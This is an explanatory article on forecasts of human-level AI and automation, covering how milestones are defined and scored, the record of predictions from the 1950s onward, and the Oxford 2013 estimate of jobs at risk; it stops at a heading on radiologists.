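# When human-level AI and capable robots might arrive: the forecasts and their record

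## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are stated and scored

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will match people across most of the work that people do. Computer scientists began publishing such estimates in the 1950s. Today AI researchers give dates in surveys, analysts derive them from trends in computing power, and the heads of AI companies name years in interviews. Related forecasts concern robots that could do physical work. The dates differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organization RAND, traced much of the apparent disagreement to people using one name for different events. It also found that people with the same definition, employer and data still reach very different conclusions.

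### The events

The largest surveys of AI researchers use two definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

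To count as HLMI, a machine must do the work both better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that translates novels better than any human translator, but at ten times the fee, does not count. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the definition as "better or more cheaply", which would also include a machine that translates cheaply but badly.

Respondents expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, decades before full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations. In the latest round, taken in December 2024, the forecasts were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much, but one of their guesses is that people picture physical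 work when they think of occupations and forget it when they think of tasks.

Other researchers have used HLMI for a weaker standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and requires doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A machine could meet that standard even if the better half of workers in every profession still outperformed it.

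Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed meaning. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, requires AGI to meet four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours finds this definition too strict, because it requires robots, and too loose, because an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% thought AGI was already here under a definition that counts only intellectual tasks, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

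"Transformative AI" means AI with an impact at least as big as the industrial revolution's. The definition doesn't specify which abilities the AI needs.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for a scenario called AI 2027, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so capable that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The definition comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
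- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes this concrete: given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at the same time.

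AC and SAR concern only the work of an AI company. Forecasters watch them because an AI that speeds up AI research could make every later milestone arrive sooner.

An AI system might do everything a person can do at a desk, better than any expert and at a lower price, but be unable to control a robot well enough to clean a kitchen. Such a system would count as human-level AI under some definitions but not others.

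| Event | Has the desk-work system reached it? |
|---|---|
| AC and SAR | Yes. Coding and AI research happen at a computer. |
| TED-AI | Yes. The test covers remote jobs only. |
| AGI in the Cybernews poll | Yes. Only intellectual tasks count. |
| AGI as Sarma and colleagues use it | Unclear. It depends on whether desk work makes up most economically valuable work. |
| AGI on Metaculus | No. It lacks the robotic abilities. |
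| HLMI in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Almost certainly not. Manual work fills more than a tenth of the task list. |
| HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it | No. Cleaning a kitchen is a task. |
| FAOL | No. Cleaning is an occupation. |
| Transformative AI | Unclear. It depends on what the system does to the economy. |

### Feasibility, adoption and conditions

Grace and colleagues attached the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to both of their definitions. They counted a single task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, get a machine to do it in less than a year. Wiring new houses would be feasible once such a lab could, in that time, produce a robot that does it better and more cheaply than an electrician. Building codes, insurers and a shortage of robots might still keep electricians in work for another twenty years, but that wouldn't make a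 forecast of feasibility wrong.

People easily confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey's wording rules this out, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their own respondents read FAOL the same way.

People can also disagree about the economy because they expect different things of AI's abilities, or of the effects those abilities will have. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of the AI company Anthropic. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do at work, but only 5% of US workers thought this about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength. This suggests that the two groups disagree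 mainly about what AI will be able to do.

Many forecast dates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The AI Futures Project was for a long time unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed that there would be none. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the project settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

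That condition now matters. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If such a slowdown happens, a forecast that assumed none becomes void and can't be marked wrong. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a slowdown, so the same person's unconditional date should be later than their conditional one.

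### Reading a spread of years

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about when an event will happen. A fuller forecast gives the years by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The 50% year is called the median. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 for the arrival of an Automated Coder. Lifland therefore saw a 10% chance that it would arrive within about eighteen months and a 10% chance that it would not have arrived by 2085.

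The late side of such a forecast is nearly always the longer one, partly because the event cannot come earlier than today, while nothing limits how late it can come. If a forecaster gives the event a 7% chance in each coming year, provided that it has not happened yet, the chance that it still has not happened after *t* years is 0.93 to the power *t*. That chance falls to 90% after a year and a half, 50% after nine and a half years, and 10% only after nearly 32 years.

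Lifland's tail is longer still, so the yearly chance implied by the forecast must drop, from an average of about 11% a year between the 10% and 50% points to about 3% between the 50% and 90% points. One reason given is that AI companies cannot expand computing power, investment and staff at present rates forever, because they will run into limits on chips, energy and recruitment. If the milestone does not come during the years of fast growth, it has to come during slower ones. Also, if there is still no Automated Coder in 2032, present methods will probably have hit an obstacle that nobody foresaw.

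Survey researchers build a curve of this kind for a whole group. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and averaged the curves. They asked half of the respondents for the years that matched set probabilities and the other half for the probabilities that matched set years, because the two formats produce different dates. The averaged curve combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Researchers often draw a confidence band around it. A narrow band means that many people answered and the average is well measured, but their individual forecasts may still differ widely.

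### Scoring

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. A single 70% forecast is not necessarily a mistake if the event doesn't happen.

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

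Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast whether AI will be able to do each of ten tasks next year. Ana gives every task a 90% chance, and Ben gives every task a 60% chance. AI turns out to be able to do seven of them.

| | Score when it happens (7 times) | Score when it does not (3 times) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Ben, 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.22 |

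Ana was on the right side of seven of the ten questions but scored no better than someone who said 50% throughout, because her three confident misses added so much to her score. In general, if an event has a true chance *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first part is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. The second part comes from not knowing which events will happen. When *q* is 0.7, it is 0.21, which is the best score Ana or Ben could have achieved by giving the same number for all ten questions. A forecaster who said 70% throughout would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the seven events that happened from the three that didn't. One who said 90% for the seven and 10% for the others would have scored 0.01.

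None of this works directly on a forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2047, because the result is two decades away and a single outcome isn't enough to judge calibration. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For now, people can grade only the early part of a long-range forecast and the same forecasters' other short-term predictions. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. AI could do so by 2024 at the latest.

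A detailed scenario offers more to check. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues compared AI 2027, their 2025 scenario, with events and judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the pace it described. Three months later, they drew on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If that estimate is right, the model predicted too little acceleration, and its forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

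Checking forecasts against resolved near-term questions provides the best evidence available, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. The forecasts tend to be wrong together, because one unexpected advance, such as ChatGPT in 2022, makes dozens of them too late. Thirty resolved questions can therefore amount to far fewer than thirty independent tests. Also, a person who is good at predicting next year may have no special skill at predicting 2050.

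### AI in December 2026

AI is now strongest where someone can check the answer mechanically. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the skills that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. AI is weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and Mowshowitz still calls AI remarkably bad at writing. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal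 data that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before and that most of the gain comes from AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People still direct the research there, so the Superhuman AI Researcher has not arrived. Robots are much less advanced than software, and HLMI and FAOL, which include physical work, are further off still.

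## The first predictions, 1957 to 1973

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner speech in Pittsburgh to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon had prepared it with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
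- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

This was based on a handful of programs, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic. Other groups had computers that could design small electric motors, play checkers fairly well, or compose counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. Simon admitted that there were still very few such examples. He also made a larger prediction, without a date, that machines would eventually handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

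Simon later predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) for this sentence, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face services.

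Comparative advantage doesn't limit what machines can do. Suppose a machine is ten times as fast as a person at bookkeeping and twice as fast at digging. If there are only a few such machines, they should do the bookkeeping and leave the digging to people, even though they are better at both. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't qualify Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was wrong. His guess about which work people would keep longest has been much more accurate, since robots still lag far behind software.

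In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years and calls Minsky clearly overoptimistic.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
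| Chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| Important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a stricter one |
| Music that critics value | 1967 | Around the 1990s, with no clear date |
| Psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Any human work (Simon) | 1980 | Has not happened |
| AI substantially solved (Minsky) | About 1997 | Missed; arguable in 2026 |

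Some of these grades depend on how a word in the prediction is interpreted. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few mathematicians would call it important. The Riemann hypothesis is certainly important, and Mowshowitz recounts that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. But Alpöge is a human mathematician, and Riemann thought of the statement. By the 1990s David Cope's programs were writing imitations of classical composers that some listeners mistook for the composers' own work, though Simon and Newell may not have had imitations in mind when they made their prediction about music.

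In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, an even bolder forecast that probably shouldn't count as his. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser distrusts the article because the journalist, Brad Darrach, made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

### Why early success misled them

The Logic Theorist proved a few simple theorems, but on anything harder its searches soon became far too slow, according to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*. In his survey of AI, which opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the British mathematician James Lighthill described this problem, the "combinatorial explosion", as the main general cause of the field's disappointments.

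If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that looks two moves ahead must examine 900 lines of play. Four moves ahead there are 810,000, and six moves ahead 729 million. A computer ten times as fast can't look even one move further. A program can therefore do well on a small problem and be useless on a slightly larger one of the same kind.

Knowledge can make the search unnecessary. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gives the example of trying to cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corner squares are cut off. A program that tries arrangements one after another will never finish. But every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners have the same color, so the dominoes can't cover the board. In 1972 nobody knew how to write a program that would find such a shortcut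 itself. Programmers supplied the knowledge by hand, separately for each problem. The best chess programs scored positions with a formula that human players had worked out, and Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in them was human and the computer contributed mainly speed.

A formula for scoring chess positions was no help in translating Russian. Many of the first researchers had hoped otherwise. According to histories that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever fully understood chess would understand the core of human thought.

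People also misjudge which tasks are hard. Michie remarked that a lifetime of practice makes everyone a grandmaster at finding their way around and using their hands, so people assume these things are simple. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon did not need to plan, because its programmers could foresee every likely situation. Michie thought going down to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and no programmer could list everything that might happen on the way.

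Some people saw part of this at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a report for RAND, and AI researchers hardly responded. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer.

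### The poll of 1972 and the Lighthill report

Simon and Minsky were not typical. Michie reports a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Only the last group has been right so far.

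The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost all later surveys have a shorter median, of 30 to 40 years. The comparison is rough because there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years may have had to choose 50. Little else is known about how the poll worked. Still, the result doesn't fit the usual story that early computer scientists as a group expected thinking machines very soon. People who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to announce it, and AI Impacts found that surveys generally give dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements do. Michie himself warned that there was no objective basis for such forecasts.

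Lighthill was more pessimistic. The Science Research Council, which funded much of British science, had asked him for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and corresponding. He found respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in modeling the brain by computer. He thought the work meant to connect these areas, on general-purpose robots and problem solvers, had failed. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect general systems in the twentieth century.

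Lighthill was right about that. He also forecast that for the next 25 years the successful programs would be those with detailed knowledge of one subject, and the expert systems of the 1980s fit his forecast. One that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But he also wrote that handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach", and within those 25 years banks had machines that read the amounts on handwritten checks. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000.

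British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report. Most researchers elsewhere had also become wary of predicting dates. One large collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, according to Muehlhauser.

### Is it always twenty years away?

For much of this history, hardly anyone gave a date for human-level AI, which counts against the old joke that it is always twenty years away. The joke does fit some people, such as the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 he predicted a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, in 1962 an intelligence explosion in 16 years, and in 1970 an "ultraintelligent machine" in 24 years.

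Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke on a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The most common forecasts were 16 to 25 years ahead, but these made up only 34 of the 95. They found less support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive around the time of their own death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of it.

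Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Of 62 expert predictions, 34% fell into the 16-to-25-year range, against 39% of 33 non-expert ones, and the two sets looked alike overall. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The database had no column for who was an expert. They had misread a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, where one of the options was "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert.

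Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers trying to build AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The researchers trying to build AGI may have been the most optimistic because they know more or because optimists choose that career, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

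Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. I would not make much of this. Only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to be fairly short-range.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI, using the edited version of the database. A correlation near zero is consistent with the joke that AI always seems the same number of years away. But most of the predictions come from one or two decades, and about 70% come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. All six predictions from before 1980 gave fewer years until AI than the median.

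### What a record of failure implies

A forecast that stays twenty years ahead can be reasonable. If human-level AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would stay twenty years away until it arrived. But nobody knows the yearly chance, and each year without success is some evidence that it is lower than people thought.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates how much lower. Davidson forecasts AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The simplest version of the model starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and treats each year since then as one trial with the same unknown chance of success.

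Let *p* be the chance that a forecaster would have given to the very first year. The model treats the forecaster as having already seen one success and *b* = 1/*p* − 1 failures. After *n* real years of failure there are *b* + *n* failures to set against that one success, so the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). If it does, the chance for the year after is (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and the chance that all of the next *m* years fail is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* years is what remains:

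*m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With *p* = 1/300, 70 failed years and a ten-year horizon, this is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. The answer depends heavily on *p*:

| First-year chance | Chance within ten years, seen from 1956 | The same, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/21 | 33% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The top row shows the estimates of someone who, in 1956, thought AGI as likely as not within twenty years. Seventy years of failure should have cut that person's estimated chance of AGI within ten years by more than two thirds and moved their median from 20 years away to 90. The same failures change little for someone who started at 1/300, because they never expected early success. The failed predictions of the 1960s are therefore good evidence against the people who made them, but weak evidence against a forecaster who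 always expected a long wait.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so Davidson also counts trials in researcher-years and in computing power. If one trial is the average yearly growth in the research workforce or computing power since 1956, and that growth is now three times as fast, the next ten years contain 30 trials. The chance then rises from 2.6% to 30/(299 + 70 + 30), or 7.5%.

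Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. Using calendar years alone, with *p* = 1/300, would have given about 4%. The shorter *Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) gives a central estimate of 20% for 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

One LessWrong commenter called the model useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. A more serious objection is that the rule ignores what machines can do. It treats 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion, as one more failed year, like 1975. It would give the same 2.6% today if AI still lost to club chess players and had never proved a theorem. Davidson offers the estimate as a prior, a starting point to revise in light of other evidence. Counting trials in computing power brings in a little of that evidence,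 but it measures only the resources going into AI research, not the results.

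## Jobs at risk: the Oxford estimate of 2013 and the prediction about radiologists

Some forecasters have asked which jobs machines will take first, rather than when machines will do all human work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to pass, and thought that by 2030 people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor, and it proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. US unemployment fell from about 5% at the time to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of people with jobs rose by over 8 million.

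Machines did replace many workers in particular jobs. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) point out that agriculture employed more than 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. They also credit Herbert Simon with correctly predicting, in 1960, that computers would take over routine work that follows explicit rules. Jobs made up mostly of such work have declined since 1980.

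### How the 47% was calculated

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The Future of Employment* (2013), where the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do at work, and grouped its entries into 702 occupations. Working from the task descriptions, they and other machine-learning researchers labeled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do every task in the job, and a 0 if not. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, accountants and taxi drivers, and a 0 to 33, including surgeons, clergy and plumbers.

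To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they chose nine O*NET ratings that measure how much a job depends on three "engineering bottlenecks". These were kinds of work that they expected to resist automation for another decade or two:

- Perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces). Robots were bad at recognizing things in clutter and at handling irregular objects.
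- Creative intelligence (originality, fine arts). Programs could produce novelty, but nobody could define a good idea precisely enough to program a computer to look for one.
- Social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). Programs could not reliably read human emotions, let alone respond well to them.

The ratings are tied to example tasks. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

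A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gave every occupation a score *f* and turned the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 3 becomes 95%, and a score of −3 becomes 5%. The result could differ from the label people had assigned. They had labeled waiters 0, but waiters' ratings resembled those of automatable jobs, so the classifier gave waiters 94%. Osborne and Frey later said that Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the classifier right. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, and about two million Americans still wait tables.

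Finally, Frey and Osborne added up employment in all occupations with a probability above 70%, and got 47%. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk, between 30% and 70%, and 33% was at low risk.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given a random pair of occupations, one labeled automatable and the other not, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 90% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that the labels were correct. They acknowledged that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it.

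### What the number meant

The 47% is an estimate of feasibility. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they didn't try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear or be created.

The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that "The Future of Employment" rated more than 70% likely to be automatable, not the expected share of jobs that machines could do. The total includes everyone in an occupation rated 71%, but no maids or delivery drivers, whose occupations were both rated 69%.

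Osborne and Frey overstated their case when they wrote in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction". In 2013 they had called the probabilities a rough timeline, and had expected automation to replace most transportation and logistics workers and most office support staff in a first wave, then slow down.

### Why another method gave 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks and other characteristics were related to the Oxford scores, and calculated a new score for each worker. Only 9% of US workers scored above 70%. In Germany the share was 12%, whereas researchers had earlier found 59% by applying the Oxford scores directly to German occupations.

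Their examples show where the difference comes from. Bookkeeping clerks had an Oxford score of 98%, but only 24% of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the score was 92% and the share was 4%.

The cutoff makes the difference much larger. Suppose that 100 bookkeepers all score 75%, which puts them all at high risk. A survey then shows that 40 of them process invoices alone and should score 95%, while 60 spend part of the day with clients and should score 62%. The average is still about 75%, but only 40 bookkeepers are at high risk. Hyee reports that a later OECD study put 14% of jobs across its countries above the cutoff, and 10% in the United States. Yet according to Osborne and Frey, the median job in that study had a 48% chance of being automated.

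Some of the drop may also come from the statistical method alone. A model that explains the Oxford scores imperfectly will produce scores less extreme than the originals, so fewer will be above 70%.

Osborne and Frey had two good replies. First, Arntz and colleagues included workers' income, education and sex in their model. This makes a taxi driver with a doctorate look safer from automation than one without, although the same driverless car could replace both. Second, companies rearrange work to suit machines. Frey and Osborne's later article, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, gives the example of lamplighters. Cities replaced them by installing electric lights that were switched on from a substation, not by building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Similarly, talking with customers doesn't protect a salesperson's job if the customers start buying online.

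So 47% probably overestimates the share of workers whose jobs a machine could take over as they are now organized, and 9% probably underestimates the share who could lose their jobs once companies reorganize. The two figures also aren't independent evidence about what machines can do, because both are based on the same 70 labels.

### What happened to the jobs

Frey and Osborne made no forecast of total employment, so the growth of more than 20 million in US employment since 2013 doesn't by itself refute them. A fairer test is whether the occupations they ranked as most exposed did worse than the others.

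Occupations with higher risk scores in the Oxford estimate did fare worse, but only somewhat. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compared the scores with employment from 2013 to 2021. The correlation between risk and job loss was 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in job loss between occupations. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, whose risk score was 99%, and shrank by 8.9% among recreational therapists, who had the lowest score of the 702 occupations. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) found that across 21 countries, employment over roughly the same decade grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones.

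Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the medium-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. These averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size. Without fashion models, whose numbers more than doubled, the high-risk group's average would also have fallen by about 6%. The 70 occupations are not a representative sample, because they come from lists of those where a chatbot is most and least useful. The period also includes the pandemic.

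| Occupation | Oxford score (2013) | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Models | 98% | +131% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | 93% | +28% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −7% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | +4% |

The ranking was therefore somewhat informative, but the large first wave has not come. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not expect it by 2033, when Frey and Osborne's two decades end. It projects that from 2024 to 2034 employment will fall by 3.9% in office and administrative support and by 1.1% in production.

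### The bottlenecks fell in the wrong order

Frey and Osborne expected engineers to make gradual progress on perception and manipulation before a second wave of automation reached jobs protected by creative and social intelligence. Since then, AI has advanced fastest in creative and social tasks that people do at a computer. In 2013, they gave application developers a 4% chance of being automated, mathematicians 5% and graphic designers 8%, compared with 77% for dishwashers and 88% for construction laborers. AI now writes software and proves famous theorems, but robots still can't replace a dishwasher in an ordinary restaurant kitchen.

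The classifier contributed to this mistake. In the text of the 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that much of a software engineer's work might soon be automatable. But a developer's job rates high on originality, and the classifier had learned from the labels to associate originality with a low risk of automation.

Social intelligence turned out to be easier to imitate in text than they had thought. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. But doing well on such a test is quite different from calming an angry customer.

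In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne conceded that AI could now replace people in many online interactions, and concluded that any task a person can do remotely could be automated. They thought people would keep work that depends on trust built in person, on truly original ideas, or on handling the physical world when mistakes have serious consequences. They expected telemarketers, copy editors and forklift drivers to lose their jobs to machines. By 2024 the numbers of telemarketers and proofreaders had fallen sharply, but the number of forklift drivers had risen.

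They also made a new forecast that the best language models might already be near their limit, because training data was running out, chips would stop improving so quickly, and larger models would still make things up. The AI of 2026 is far beyond the models they had in mind. But the forecast is hard to grade, because they allowed for "major breakthroughs", and training models to reason at length may count as one. In a footnote, they noted that false statements are easier to eliminate where there is a clear test of truth, which fits AI's present strength in mathematics and programming.

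### Radiologists

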